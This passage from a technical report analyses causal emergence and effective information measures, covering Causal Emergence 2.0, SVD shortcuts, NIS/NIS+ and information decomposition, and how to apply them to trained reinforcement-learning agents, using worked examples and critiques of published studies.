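Because a system has many possible paths, the result can depend on which one the analyst picks. Jansma and Hoel remove this dependence by considering all of them. They credit a partition only with the effectiveness it has beyond that of the most effective finer partition from which it can be built. In a five-state example with a source, a two-state cycle and two sinks, only five of the 52 partitions receive any credit, and the one that receives the most separates the source, the cycle and the sinks. For networks with 40 states, where a full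 search is infeasible, they sample paths with an algorithm that repeatedly follows the best available merges.

Hoel argues that this version finds emergence that EI misses. His example is a "block model" with two groups of four states, where each state leads at random to any member of its own group. EI is 1 bit at both levels, so the EI gap is zero, but effectiveness rises from 1/3 at the micro-level to 1 at the macro-level. The groups are equal in size, so each macro-level weight is the sum of its micro-level weights, as Aaronson demanded. Jansma and Hoel conclude that the earlier mathematical criticisms no longer apply.

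They are right that a gain in effectiveness doesn't require mismatched weights. But effectiveness is still mutual information divided by log₂ n, whatever the weights. With matched weights, the data-processing inequality says that the information can't rise when states merge, so any gain must come from the smaller divisor. The table applies this to four systems, with uniform weights on the original states and the same weights added up for the groups:

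| System | States before and after | Information (bits) | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block model | 8 → 2 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 1.00 |
| Eight-state chain | 8 → 2 | 0.54 → 0.54 | 0.18 → 0.54 |
| Ring of AND gates | 64 → 8 | 2.43 → 2.43 | 0.41 → 0.81 |
| Cycle of four, plus three fixed states | 7 → 4 | 2.39 → 1.66 | 0.85 → 0.83 |

The system in the bottom row is built with Jansma and Hoel's recipe for systems with a single emergent level, in which one of the 877 partitions accounts for all the causal emergence. Each state in the cycle stays put with probability 0.2 and moves to the next with probability 0.8, while each of the other three states always stays put. Merging the cycle into one state removes all the randomness. With uniform weights at each level, as Jansma and Hoel use, effectiveness rises from 0.85 to 1. With matched weights it falls slightly, because merging also discards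 information about where the system is in the cycle. Causal emergence 2.0 can therefore occur with matched weights, but whether it occurs in a given system may still depend on the choice of weights.

Hoel also runs his analysis with plain sufficiency and necessity in place of determinism and degeneracy. The argument about the divisor doesn't cover that version, but the gains in that version have the same source as those in Eells's measure. In the block model, any exact next state has probability 1/4, while the group has probability 1.

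The part of the reply that still holds is a claim about efficiency. A gain in effectiveness means that a larger share of the distinctions in a description affect what happens next. That is a good reason to prefer one model over another, and it is useful to an engineer who wants to control a system. But the gain doesn't mean that the macro level determines anything about the future that the micro level leaves open.

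The size of the gain also depends on how finely the analyst first describes the system. For example, a light switch that stays where it is put has an effectiveness of 1. Dividing each position into four sub-states, among which the switch moves at random with no effect on anything else, gives the block model and lowers effectiveness to 1/3. Merging the sub-states then produces a gain of 2/3, although the switch works exactly as it did before. Recording an agent's activity in needless detail could create causal emergence in the same way.

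### A shortcut through singular values

All of these methods need a search over partitions. *Dynamical reversibility and a new theory of causal emergence based on SVD* (Jiang Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to avoid that search using singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD separates a matrix into independent directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix transmits differences along that direction. If all the singular values of a transition matrix are 1, the matrix is a permutation, and the chain can be run backwards without error. A singular value of zero means that some difference between states disappears after one step.

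In its simplest form, as Liu and Zhang describe it, the method takes the average of the r singular values that exceed a chosen threshold and subtracts the average of all n:

ΔΓ = (1/r) Σ σᵢ (the r largest) − (1/n) Σ σᵢ (all n)

The eight-state chain has two singular values of 1 and six of 0. The nonzero values average 1 and all eight average 0.25, so ΔΓ is 0.75. The two nonzero values correspond to the two groups. For a permutation, every singular value is 1, so ΔΓ is 0.

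Hoel considers this a precise way to estimate the largest available gain in EI. It can't be exact, however, because the block model and the eight-state chain have the same singular values, and therefore the same ΔΓ of 0.75, but their EI gaps are zero and 0.46 bits respectively. ΔΓ also depends on the threshold. Hoel shifted a little probability in the block model towards staying in the same state, which turned the six zeros into small positive numbers. With a threshold near zero, the method then kept all eight values and ΔΓ fell to zero. For Causal Emergence 2.0, he suggests discarding the largest singular value, then subtracting the average of the remaining values from the largest of them. This gives 0.86 for the block model, the same as its gain in sufficiency and necessity.

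A positive ΔΓ suggests that a better macro-level description exists, but doesn't identify which states to group. Deleting the small singular values doesn't produce a usable macro-level matrix either, because the result can have negative entries and rows that don't add up to 1, as Liu and Zhang point out. To find the groups, Zhang and colleagues project the rows onto the strongest directions, cluster the rows that end up close together, and build a macro-level matrix from how often the system moves between clusters in the long run. Those long-run frequencies replace the equal weights of step 3, which changes the result unless the partition is lumpable. The shortcut removes the search over partitions, but it still requires the complete micro-level transition matrix.

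## Choosing which part of the agent to measure

Every calculation of EI so far began with a list of states and a transition matrix. A trained agent comes with neither, so an analyst first has to choose what to measure. There are three candidates:

| What to measure | What the experimenter sets or records | What "the agent's future" means |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop chain | Sets the environment's state, then lets the policy act | The environment's next state |
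| Policy network as an input-output mechanism | Sets the network's input | The action |
| Latent trajectory | Records hidden activations during an episode | The next activations |

Pigozzi and Levin chose the latent trajectory of a 64-neuron layer, partly because the layer is the same size in every task. The choice matters because the same agent can have a high causal emergence score for one part and zero for another.

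### The closed-loop chain

An environment and a fixed policy that acts in it together form a Markov chain, the closed-loop chain. Training has to have stopped, since each update to the policy changes the transition probabilities. To get from state s to state s′, the agent must take some action a, and the environment must respond to that action by moving to s′. The policy takes the action with probability π(a | s), and the environment responds in this way with probability P(s′ | s, a). The probability of both is their product. The agent takes only one action at a time, so the products for the different actions add up:

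P(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

The sum runs over the actions a. Computing it for every pair of states fills in the transition matrix. The actions don't appear in the matrix because they are now part of the mechanism that leads from one state to the next.

The agent and the environment affect each other, but a causal analysis is still possible. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* explains that giving every variable a separate copy for each time step removes the circularity.

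Many agents see only sensor readings rather than the full state. *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping* (2015) describes the loop for an agent without memory and includes the probability of each sensor reading given the state of the world. The formula then has a third factor and a second sum, over the readings.

An agent with memory needs a larger chain. A recurrent network carries a hidden state h from one step to the next, so two agents in the same environment state s may act differently if their hidden states differ. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the pair (s, h) as the state of the system. If the environment has 100 states and the memory has 100, the transition matrix has 10,000 rows.

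### A world with four cells

This example compares EI under different policies in a made-up world, using values calculated for this report. Cells 1, 2 and 3 form room A, and cell 4 is room B. The agent can take two actions from any cell. "Go to A" puts it in a random cell of room A, and "go to B" puts it in cell 4. The macro-level description records only which room the agent is in.

If the agent tosses a coin to choose its action, every row of the matrix is 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2. The rows are identical, so EI is zero. If the agent always stays in its present room, the result is the earlier chain with states A to D, which has an EI of 0.81 bits, or 1 bit after grouping. The table adds two more policies, and its last two columns are for the micro level:

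| Policy | Micro-level EI | Macro-level EI | EI gap | Determinism | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Always stay in the present room | 0.81 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Always change rooms | 0.81 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Always go to cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Staying in a room and changing rooms are opposite behaviours, but they have the same effective information (EI) because in both cases you can tell from the agent's next room which room it came from.

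Now suppose that the agent earns a reward for being in cell 4. The best policy is always to go there, but it has the same one-step EI as choosing moves by coin toss. Under either policy, where the agent ends up gives no information about where it started. Determinism and degeneracy do distinguish the policies, since both are 1 for the best policy and about 0.10 for the random one. Anyone who compares policies by EI should report these two coefficients as well.

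Hoel calls high degeneracy "a mark of attractor dynamics". An attractor is a state or set of states that a system approaches from many starting points. This seems to be in tension with his view that purposive behaviour requires causal emergence, since Romeo, for example, looks purposive largely because he ends up with Juliet wherever he starts.

The result also depends on what happens after the agent reaches its goal. Many simulated tasks then end the episode and begin another, and Li and colleagues include these resets in the chain as sudden jumps. Suppose that reaching cell 4 ends the episode and that the next one begins in a random cell of room A. Cell 4 then leads to room A whatever the policy does, so the successful policy, which always goes to cell 4, has the same matrix as a policy that always changes rooms. Its EI rises from 0 to 0.81 bits, and an EI gap of 0.19 bits appears, although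 the policy hasn't changed.

### The length of a step

In the four-cell world, the agent can reach either room in one step. Most tasks take longer. Suppose the four cells form a corridor instead, with the goal at cell 4, and each action moves the agent one cell to the left or right. At either end, an agent that walks into the wall stays where it is. One policy always walks right, and another tosses a coin before each move. Their EI in bits depends on how many moves count as one step:

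| Moves per step | Always walk right | Choose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.19 |

The policy that seeks the goal has the higher EI over one or two moves but the lower EI over three, because by then the agent has reached cell 4 from every starting point. Two researchers who chose different step lengths could therefore rank these policies in opposite orders. A comparison of trained agents should cover several step lengths, from a single action to roughly the length of the task.

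Li and colleagues found this kind of convergence in recurrent policies they trained on mazes and simple video games. They ran pairs of simulations that were identical except for a tiny disturbance and measured whether the two drew together or apart. The difference mostly shrank with trained policies and grew with randomly initialised networks. That alone suggests that EI would fall as the step gets longer. However, the trained policies settled into repeating loops rather than single states. An agent's position along a loop can persist for a long time, and when it does, EI need not fall, as with the earlier permutation chain.

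### States the policy never visits

Setting every state with equal frequency puts the agent in states its policy would never reach. An agent that starts in room A and always stays in its room never enters cell 4, yet its EI of 0.81 bits comes entirely from the contrast between that cell and the other three. If the analyst deletes cell 4 from the list, the three remaining rows are identical and EI is zero.

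In this world the intervention seems fair, because the policy would keep the agent in room B if someone put it there. It is harder to justify for a lander, because a complete list of positions, speeds and tilts would include a craft upside down at full speed just above the ground. If training never included anything similar, the network's response there is largely arbitrary. EI still counts that state as much as a normal approach to the pad, so if nine-tenths of the listed states are of this kind, they make up nine-tenths of the average.

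One compromise is to start from states the policy visits and disturb them moderately. Li and colleagues do this by disturbing either the environment or the network's memory during a run and watching the system return to its loop. This is still an intervention, but it no longer weights all possible states equally, so the result isn't EI in Hoel's sense. An EI value means little without the list of states used to calculate it.

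### Where the agent ends

The list of states also depends on what counts as the agent. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) describes a program that learns to play video games from the screen. Programmers usually shrink the image before its neural network receives it, and this step could count as part of either the environment or the agent. Many learning algorithms behave identically either way, but some quantities theorists use to analyse them, including the expected reward from each state under the best policy, can change.

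The same problem affects the EI gap. Suppose the agent in the four-cell world always stays in its present room and has a sensor that detects only which room it is in. If the sensor is part of the agent, the environment has four states and the EI gap is 0.19 bits. If the sensor is part of the environment, the agent receives one of two states, the micro-level EI is already 1 bit, and there is no gap. Moving the sensor into the environment coarse-grains the states before EI is measured, so causal emergence disappears even though the agent's behaviour has not changed.

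In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every measurement of agency is relative to a "reference frame", a set of choices about where the agent's boundary lies, which variables can count as causes of its actions, what counts as a goal and what counts as adapting. Drawing on Jiang, they note that the boundary could enclose all the layers of the agent's neural network or only the last few, and could include or exclude its random-number generator.

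The EI of the coin-tossing policy depends on whether the state includes the random-number generator. EI is zero when the coin is left out. If the coin's result is part of the state, the experimenter sets the coin as well as the cell, and a fresh toss follows each step. The coin's set value can then be inferred from the next room, so EI is 1 bit, which is higher than it was for always staying in the present room.

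Abel and colleagues argue that these choices are arbitrary, though their argument is philosophical rather than a formal proof. "Arbitrary" seems too strong when the measurement has a purpose. Someone who wants to know what an agent would do if it were moved has a good reason to set the cell and leave the coin alone. Still, they are right that the analyst has to choose before measuring and can't use EI to make the choice.

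### Testing the policy network alone

An experimenter can leave the environment out of the measurement by testing only the policy network. She sets the network's input to each possible value equally often, records the action, and computes the mutual information between input and action. The "future" is then only the action, not its effects on the environment.

In the four-cell world, this gives the same EI as the closed-loop chain, because the agent's action can always be inferred from its next cell. But if someone disconnects the controls so that the agent can't move, every cell leads to itself, and the closed-loop chain has an EI of 2 bits under any policy, including the coin toss. The network's EI is still 0.81 bits for the policy of staying and zero for the coin toss. A high EI for the closed-loop chain can therefore come entirely from the environment.

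This can happen in real machines too. *Quantifying Morphological Computation* (Zahedi and Ay, 2013) discusses the Passive Dynamic Walker, a two-legged machine that walks down a slope with no motor or computer. Its successive positions depend closely on one another, but it has no policy. The paper distinguishes two ways the present state of the world can affect the next, directly and through the agent's action. One of its measures of the action's effect is the conditional mutual information I(W′; A | W), which is how much knowing the action A reduces uncertainty about the next state W′ when the present state W is already known.

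For an agent with a deterministic policy, this quantity is always zero in recorded data, because anyone who knows the present state can already work out the action. The agent that always goes to cell 4 would get no credit for getting there. If the experimenter chooses the actions at random, the measure gives 1 bit in the four-cell world, but this describes the control that the environment offers and not the use that the policy makes of it. (Empowerment, a related measure, takes the largest value that any choice of action probabilities can produce.)

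Networks with similar responses can also differ greatly in how well they perform a task. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, trained two identical recurrent networks to push a simulated mass to a target. One learned by controlling the mass, while the other learned to copy a trained network's responses to random inputs. Partway through training, the copying network became much worse at controlling the mass before it recovered, even though its responses were getting closer to the trained network's. Small errors can build up when each output affects the next input.

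Input-output tests also miss how a network's parts work together. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a recurrent network of four noisy units with a feed-forward chain. At the delay at which the networks respond, the same input gives the same output probabilities in both, so no number of input-output trials at that delay can tell them apart. But the recurrent network has an integrated information of 0.28 bits and the chain has none. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is after about 17 trials. Measuring integration, as Pigozzi and Levin do, therefore requires looking inside the network.

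### What connects one activation to the next

The latent trajectory records the agent's internal activity, but its meaning depends on the type of network. In a feed-forward policy, the hidden activations depend only on the current input, and the next input replaces them completely. *Consciousness* (2014) makes this point using Tononi's theory, under which a feed-forward network has no causes or effects within itself because its input comes from outside and its output doesn't feed back to any of its units.

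Present activations in such a policy can still predict the next ones, but only through the environment. This can happen in two ways:

- **Through the action.** The activations determine the action, which changes the environment and so changes the next input.
- **Through a common cause.** The environment's present state determines the present activations, and it also influences its own next state, which determines the next activations.

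A hidden layer's activations can predict its later activations because they influence the agent's actions, which change what it observes next, or because both sets of activations reflect the same environment. Only the first is an effect of the activations. For example, suppose an agent in a world of four cells has its controls disconnected, so it stays in the cell where it starts, which is chosen uniformly at random. If the hidden layer represents the agent's cell, successive activations share 2 bits of mutual information, but changing the activations by hand would not affect later ones.

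A recurrent policy adds an internal path, since its hidden state depends on its previous hidden state as well as on the input. Ger and Barak's model includes both paths. Their network receives the position of the mass but not its velocity, and outputs a force. They describe the whole system with one matrix, whose four blocks contain the effects of the environment on itself, the network on the environment, the environment on the network, and the network on itself (the recurrent weights).

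Setting that block to zero makes the network feed-forward. In the linear version of the model, its activations then have no effect on the activations one step later, because the network sees only the position, and the force changes the velocity first and the position one step after that. Any one-step prediction from these activations would therefore come entirely from the common cause. An analyst would have to look at least two steps ahead to find any influence of the network on its own future.

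The internal path can also get stronger during training. Ger and Barak found that the recurrent weights changed little at first, while the network learned to push against the mass's current position and made the mass overshoot. Later these weights changed, and the network began to infer the velocity and brought the mass under control. If a part-whole score rises while a recurrent agent learns, the cause could be this strengthening path, which a feed-forward agent doesn't have. Pigozzi and Levin test both kinds of network, so the same score may have a different explanation in each.

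Recording only part of a recurrent network adds another source of uncertainty. He and colleagues show that when one of four units is not recorded, networks can produce identical one-step recordings even if their integrated information differs by as much as 1.13 bits. Their result is about integrated information, not the part-whole score, but the score probably has a similar problem when an analyst records only one layer of a larger recurrent network.

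A strong internal path may have no influence on what the agent does. In *How Morphological Computation shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents*, Langer and Ay (2021) studied simulated two-wheeled robots that had to avoid the walls of a racetrack. They calculated the best policies for surviving the next two moves and varied the length of the robots' sensors. Integrated information in the controller was highest with the shortest sensors, where the controller had almost no influence on the wheels and the robots mostly reacted directly to what they touched. When Langer and Ay cut the connection from the controller to the wheels, integrated information followed the same pattern.

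A policy network of the kind that Pigozzi and Levin use can't bypass its hidden layer in this way, because it computes the action from that layer. But much of what the layer contains may have no effect on the action. In another group of robots, Langer and Ay forced all information to pass through the controller. When the sensors were longer, the controller still had almost no influence on the wheels, because the robots moved in ways that didn't depend on what they sensed. An experimenter can check for this in a trained agent by altering the hidden activations while holding the input fixed, and seeing whether the action changes.

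## Estimating effective information in neural networks

A transition matrix needs a finite list of states, which a layer of continuous activations doesn't have. Each activation can take any value in a range, so the same 64 values will almost never occur twice in a recording, and it's impossible to count how often one state follows another. To set every state with equal probability, an experimenter also has to choose a finite range, because no uniform distribution exists over an infinite one, and EI depends on that choice.

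### Dividing activations into bins

One way to estimate effective information in a neural network is to divide each neuron's range into bins and treat every combination of bins as a state. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, did this for small networks that classify iris flowers and handwritten digits. One layer at a time, they replaced the activations with independent random values, recorded the next layer's response, and computed the mutual information between the two.

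For a single connection into a sigmoid neuron, EI was highest at a weight of about 2.7. It fell at larger weights because almost every input then pushes the neuron's output close to 0 or 1, the ends of its range. By this measure, the largest weights in a network are not the most influential.

Marrow and colleagues trained three networks on each task. EI changed most while the training error was falling fastest, and stayed roughly flat once the networks began to overfit. They also split each layer's EI into sensitivity, the information each connection transmits on its own, and degeneracy, the information lost because connections overlap. In many hidden and output layers, sensitivity rose first and degeneracy later. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they trained so few networks and describe the match between curves only qualitatively.

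Binning also works only for narrow layers. Marrow and colleagues shrank the digit images to 5 × 5 pixels and left out half of the digits. With ten million random samples per measurement, their estimates levelled off only for layers of up to six neurons. At eight bins per neuron, the number of joint states grows from 262,144 for six neurons to about 6 × 10⁵⁷ for 64.

### A formula without bins

The alternative is to assume a mathematical form for the dynamics and calculate EI from it. Liu, Yuan and Zhang (2024), in *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems*, do this for systems of the form:

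x′ = Ax + noise

Here x is a list of n numbers, x′ is the list one step later, and A is a matrix with n rows and n columns. The experimenter sets x uniformly at random inside a cube with sides of length L. EI is still H(E) − H(E | C), the entropy of the next state minus the entropy that remains once the present state is known. If the noise is small compared with the spread of Ax, both terms are easy to find:

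1. The cube has a volume of Lⁿ. Multiplying by A changes that volume by a factor of |det A|, the absolute value of the matrix's determinant.
2. The entropy of a uniform distribution is the logarithm of its volume. Small noise only blurs the edges of the region, so H(E) is about ln(|det A| Lⁿ).
3. Once x is known, only the noise is uncertain. If it is Gaussian and independent in each dimension, with a standard deviation of σ, its entropy is n ln(σ√(2πe)), and √(2πe) is about 4.13.

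Subtracting gives EI in nats:

EI ≈ ln(|det A| Lⁿ) − n ln(4.13σ)

In effect, this counts how many noise-sized patches fit into the region the system can reach in one step. A larger region or less noise means more distinguishable outcomes.

The formula contains ln L once for each dimension, so doubling L adds 0.69 nats per dimension, or 44 nats for a layer of 64 neurons. Liu and colleagues require L to be at least as large as the largest value the system reaches, but they set no upper limit. They divide EI by the number of dimensions at each level before taking the difference between levels. Each level then has one ln L term, and the two terms cancel.

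### A gap that changes sign

Consider a made-up system of two numbers. At each step the first keeps 0.9 of its value and the second keeps 0.1, so A = diag(0.9, 0.1), and both receive independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The macro-level description keeps only the first number. It is exact, because the first number never depends on the second. With L = 100, the formula gives these values in nats:

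| | Both numbers | First number only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EI | 8.57 | 5.38 | −3.19 |
| EI per dimension | 4.28 | 5.38 | 1.10 |

The averaged gap is exactly ln 3 for any L. Without averaging, the macro-level scores 3.19 nats lower, which is the information the second number carries about its own future. Dropping that number raises the average only because it carries less information than the first. Gains in Causal Emergence 2.0 can likewise come from a smaller divisor.

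Without averaging, the description with more dimensions would nearly always score higher, and the comparison would show little beyond the number of variables. But the averaged gap only measures how much information each retained variable carries.

L also doesn't always cancel. Many networks use the tanh function, which confines activations between −1 and 1, so the natural choice of L is 2. The second number's contribution to the next state then ranges over only 0.2, about as much as the noise. The formula gives it −0.73 nats, which is impossible because mutual information can't be negative. A direct calculation gives 0.14 nats for the second number and 1.57 for the first, so the averaged gap is about 0.71 nats instead of 1.10. The short formula is therefore unreliable for activations with a narrow range, unless the noise is much smaller still.

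Units matter as well. Suppose the analyst records the first number at half its size. The noise in the macro-level variable halves too, and if L stays the same, the gap grows by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the same range now covers twice as much of the original variable. Liu and colleagues prevent unlimited gains of this kind by capping how far a coarse-graining may reduce the noise per dimension. The cap, η, is the analyst's choice, and it appears as a separate term in their formula for the largest possible gap:

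largest gap = average ln|λ| over the k largest − average ln|λ| over all n + η

The λs are the eigenvalues of A, the factors by which the system multiplies values along its characteristic directions. In one of their examples, four connected points exchange and lose heat, and the eigenvalues are 0.87, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.23. With η = 0, replacing the four temperatures with one weighted average gives a gap of 0.67 nats. The average follows the pattern of heat that fades most slowly, so it is a sensible summary. Yet with their noise of 0.01 and L = 2, total EI, not divided by the number of dimensions, falls from 12.3 to 3.7 nats.

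Because the formula averages over the k largest values, its result can't increase as k grows, so a description with one dimension does at least as well as one with more. (The exception is a rotating system, whose eigenvalues come in pairs that the analyst must keep or drop together.) A peak at one dimension is therefore weak evidence that a system has a single controlling variable.

### Learning the macro-level description

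In a real network, nobody knows the equations or the best coarse-graining in advance. Zhang and Liu (2022), in *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence*, present a way to learn both from recordings. Their method, NIS, works as follows for a recording of p numbers per time step:

1. An encoder converts the p numbers into p new ones without losing information. It then keeps the first q and discards the rest.
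2. A second network, the macro dynamics model, predicts the next values of those q numbers.
3. A decoder runs the encoder backwards, with random numbers in place of the discarded ones, to turn the prediction into a full set of p numbers.
4. Training adjusts the networks to bring this prediction close to the next recorded state.
5. The analyst repeats the process for different values of q, computes EI per dimension for each, and subtracts the value for q = p, the micro-level.

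Step 4 excludes the trivial encoder that turns every state into the same number, because the decoder couldn't reconstruct anything from it.

To compute EI, Zhang and Liu treat the dynamics model as a Gaussian distribution. Its output is the mean, and its typical prediction error is the noise. The network isn't linear, so its Jacobian, J, takes the place of A. This is a matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, and it varies from state to state, so its log-determinant has to be averaged over the intervention range:

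gap = (1/q) E[ln|det J_macro|] − (1/p) E[ln|det J_micro|] − (mean ln σ_macro − mean ln σ_micro)

Their printed version uses variances where this one uses standard deviations, and using variances would count the noise twice. Published values may therefore depend on which version the code uses, so it helps to check the code before comparing them.

Zhang and Liu tested NIS on the eight-state chain from earlier, with each state written as a list of seven 0s and one 1. The gap peaked at q = 1, and the encoder gave states 1 to 7 nearly the same value and state 8 a different one. This is the grouping Hoel found, although nothing in the training data indicated it.

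NIS trains for accurate prediction and considers EI only when choosing q. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, extend it to NIS+, which also trains the encoder to increase EI. They add a network that works backwards and estimates the present macro-level state from the next one. If it succeeds, the next state contains a lot of information about the present one, so training for a low backward error pushes the mutual information up. To imitate a uniform intervention, they give rare macro-level states more weight and common ones less. The full loss is:

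Σ w ‖y − g(y′)‖ + λ ‖x̂′ − x′‖

The first term is the weighted backward error, where y and y′ are successive macro-level states, g is the backward network and w is the weight. The second term is the error in predicting the next micro-level state, where λ sets its relative importance. Yang and colleagues consider a result reliable only if the average prediction error is below 0.3 standard deviations of the data.

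### Flocks and brains

Yang and colleagues ran one experiment with 64 variables, the same number as in Pigozzi and Levin's hidden layers. They simulated 16 birds, each described by two coordinates of position and two of velocity, and divided them into two groups that turned at different rates. Of the macro-level sizes they tried, q = 8 gave the largest gap. Four of the eight macro-level variables depended mainly on the first group and four on the second, so the method recovered the division built into the simulation.

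Adding errors to the recorded positions and velocities increased the gap, as long as prediction stayed accurate enough, while adding randomness to the birds' own turning reduced it. Coarse-graining can average out recording errors but can't remove randomness from the flock's behaviour. Part of a measured gap can therefore come from recording errors rather than the system itself. This should be less of a problem for an artificial agent, since a researcher can read its activations exactly.

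Yang and colleagues also compared NIS+ with a test derived from Rosas and colleagues' part-whole definition, using a simulated epidemic. The recorded data were noisy copies of two underlying variables. NIS+ gave a positive gap at every noise level below 0.01, but the part-whole test was positive only above 0.001. Yang and colleagues consider the NIS+ result more reasonable. However, the part-whole test can confirm emergence but can't rule it out, so its negative values don't contradict NIS+.

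The brain studies are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues applied NIS+ to brain scans of 830 people watching a film, reduced to 100 numbers per time step. The gap was largest with one variable (q = 1) and negative with 27, even though the model with 27 variables predicted later brain activity better. They suggest that the larger model was overfitting. This explanation is odd because the predictions were for people whose scans were not used in training, and overfitting normally makes such predictions worse.

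Wang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Emergence of Consciousness through Learned Multiscale Neural Dynamics in Mice*, recorded neurons across the upper surface of the brain in five mice before, during and after anaesthesia. They grouped the neurons into 32 clusters and compared descriptions with 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 dimensions. The gap in effective information always peaked at one dimension, which they call a "conscious variable". The peak does not strongly support that name, because averaging favours one dimension even in a simple linear system.

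Wang and colleagues' comparisons between conditions are better evidence. The gap was largest in awake mice and smallest under anaesthesia. EI at one dimension fell when they shuffled the recordings in time, and it was lowest for a simulated random walk with the same variance. A study of trained agents could use the same two baselines and add an untrained policy as a third. Such a study would also benefit from independent checks of the method, because Jiang Zhang is an author of the linear theory, NIS, NIS+ and the mouse study.

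### Applying the method to a trained agent

None of these studies measures the EI gap of a reinforcement learning agent. Yang and colleagues mention agents with world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will respond to an action, but only as a future use of EI maximisation to improve performance. The method could be applied to an existing policy as follows:

1. Stop training and run the policy in the simulator from widely varied starting states.
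2. Save pairs of successive environment states for the closed-loop chain, or pairs of successive hidden activations for the latent trajectory. Leave out pairs that span a reset between episodes.
3. Set some whole episodes aside for testing.
4. Train NIS+ at several values of q, including the full dimension, and repeat with different random initialisations.
5. Reject any model whose error on the test episodes is too high, then compare the remaining gaps with the baselines.

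Estimating effective information takes less work if the agent already has a world model. When the policy chooses every action, the world model gives the next state as a function of the present one, and standard software can compute that function's Jacobian. Only the macro-level description still has to be learned. The result describes the world model, which may predict the environment inaccurately, especially in states that were rare in its training.

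Collecting enough data should be manageable. Zhang and Liu trained on a million transitions for a simulated spring described by four numbers, and Yang and colleagues used 63,000 data points for the epidemic. A fast simulator can easily produce that many steps. Covering the full range of states is harder, because weighting can't make up for states the policy never reached, though varying the starting states helps with the closed-loop chain.

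Many simulated tasks and policies are deterministic. The formula gives infinite EI when there is no noise, so in practice σ comes entirely from the fitted model's errors. If poor training doubled the micro-level model's errors but left the macro-level model's unchanged, the gap between macro-level and micro-level EI would grow by 0.69 nats without any change in the agent. A model of 64 variables is usually harder to fit than a model of one, so too little training will tend to exaggerate emergence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that insufficient training can produce false results.

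A wide hidden layer can also make the estimated gap far too large. The state of a lander consists of far fewer than 64 numbers, so in a feed-forward policy the 64 activations can vary in only a few independent ways. The determinant at the micro-level is then close to zero and its logarithm is a large negative number, which inflates the gap. In the two-number system, if the factor of 0.1 shrinks towards zero, the formula's averaged gap grows without limit, but with L = 100 the true gap can never exceed 2.69 nats, half of what the first number carries. An analyst should therefore reduce the activations to the directions in which they vary before fitting anything, much as Wang and colleagues reduced their neurons to 32 clusters.

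The most serious problem is that the intervention takes place only inside the fitted model. Liu and colleagues describe setting the states uniformly as an imaginary operation with no physical meaning, and Yang and colleagues assume that the recording includes every relevant variable. A recording of a feed-forward policy's activations violates that assumption because it leaves out the environment, which is their common cause. A model fitted to the earlier agent with disconnected controls would predict each activation accurately from the last, and the formula would give the agent a high EI even though no activation affects later ones.

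For a recurrent policy, the experimenter can replace this imaginary intervention with a real one by overwriting the hidden state with random values, running the simulator for one step and recording the new hidden state. She can then fit the dynamics model to the pairs of random and new states. For a feed-forward policy, she also has to run the altered action in the environment, starting from the same environment state each time she varies the activations.

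## Measuring what the whole predicts beyond its parts

The part-whole score needs no coarse-graining, but computing it requires separating the information about the future that single parts provide from the information that only their combination provides. Mutual information can't do this by itself. If two neurons together provide 1 bit about the future, each might provide that same bit, only one might provide it, or neither might provide any of it alone.

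### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition (PID), which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, separates these cases. For two sources, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y, it divides the information that the sources provide about the target into four pieces:

- Redundant information (Red) is available from either source. Two thermometers in one room give redundant information about its temperature.
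- Unique information (Un₁ or Un₂) is available from one source but not from the other, so there is one such piece for each source.
- Synergistic information (Syn) is available only from both sources together. If two people each toss a coin, neither result alone helps to predict whether the coins match, but the two results together settle it.

The pieces have to add up to quantities that an analyst can calculate:

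I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

This leaves three equations for four unknowns, so the analyst has to add a rule, called a redundancy function, for how much information the sources share. One of the simplest is minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets Red to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Syn is then the joint information minus what the more informative source provides alone. Researchers have proposed many others. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, point out that some of the properties people want from a redundancy function are incompatible, so no single function is best for every purpose.

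### Splitting the future as well

An analyst could apply PID to a system that changes over time by using the parts' present states as the sources and the whole system's next state as the target. This would show which parts, alone or together, provide the predictive information, but not which aspects of the next state it is about. For example, information that two neurons provide only together might be about what one of them does next or about a relationship between them that neither shows alone.

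Integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which Mediano and colleagues developed, distinguishes these cases by splitting the future in the same four ways as the present. Each piece of information then has one form now and one form later, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 pieces for two parts. Mediano and colleagues sort them into six kinds:

| Form in the present | Later redundant | Later unique to part 1 | Later unique to part 2 | Later synergistic |
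|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Storage | Erasure | Erasure | Upward causation |
| Unique to part 1 | Copying | Storage | Transfer | Upward causation |
| Unique to part 2 | Copying | Transfer | Storage | Upward causation |
| Synergistic | Downward causation | Downward causation | Downward causation | Storage |

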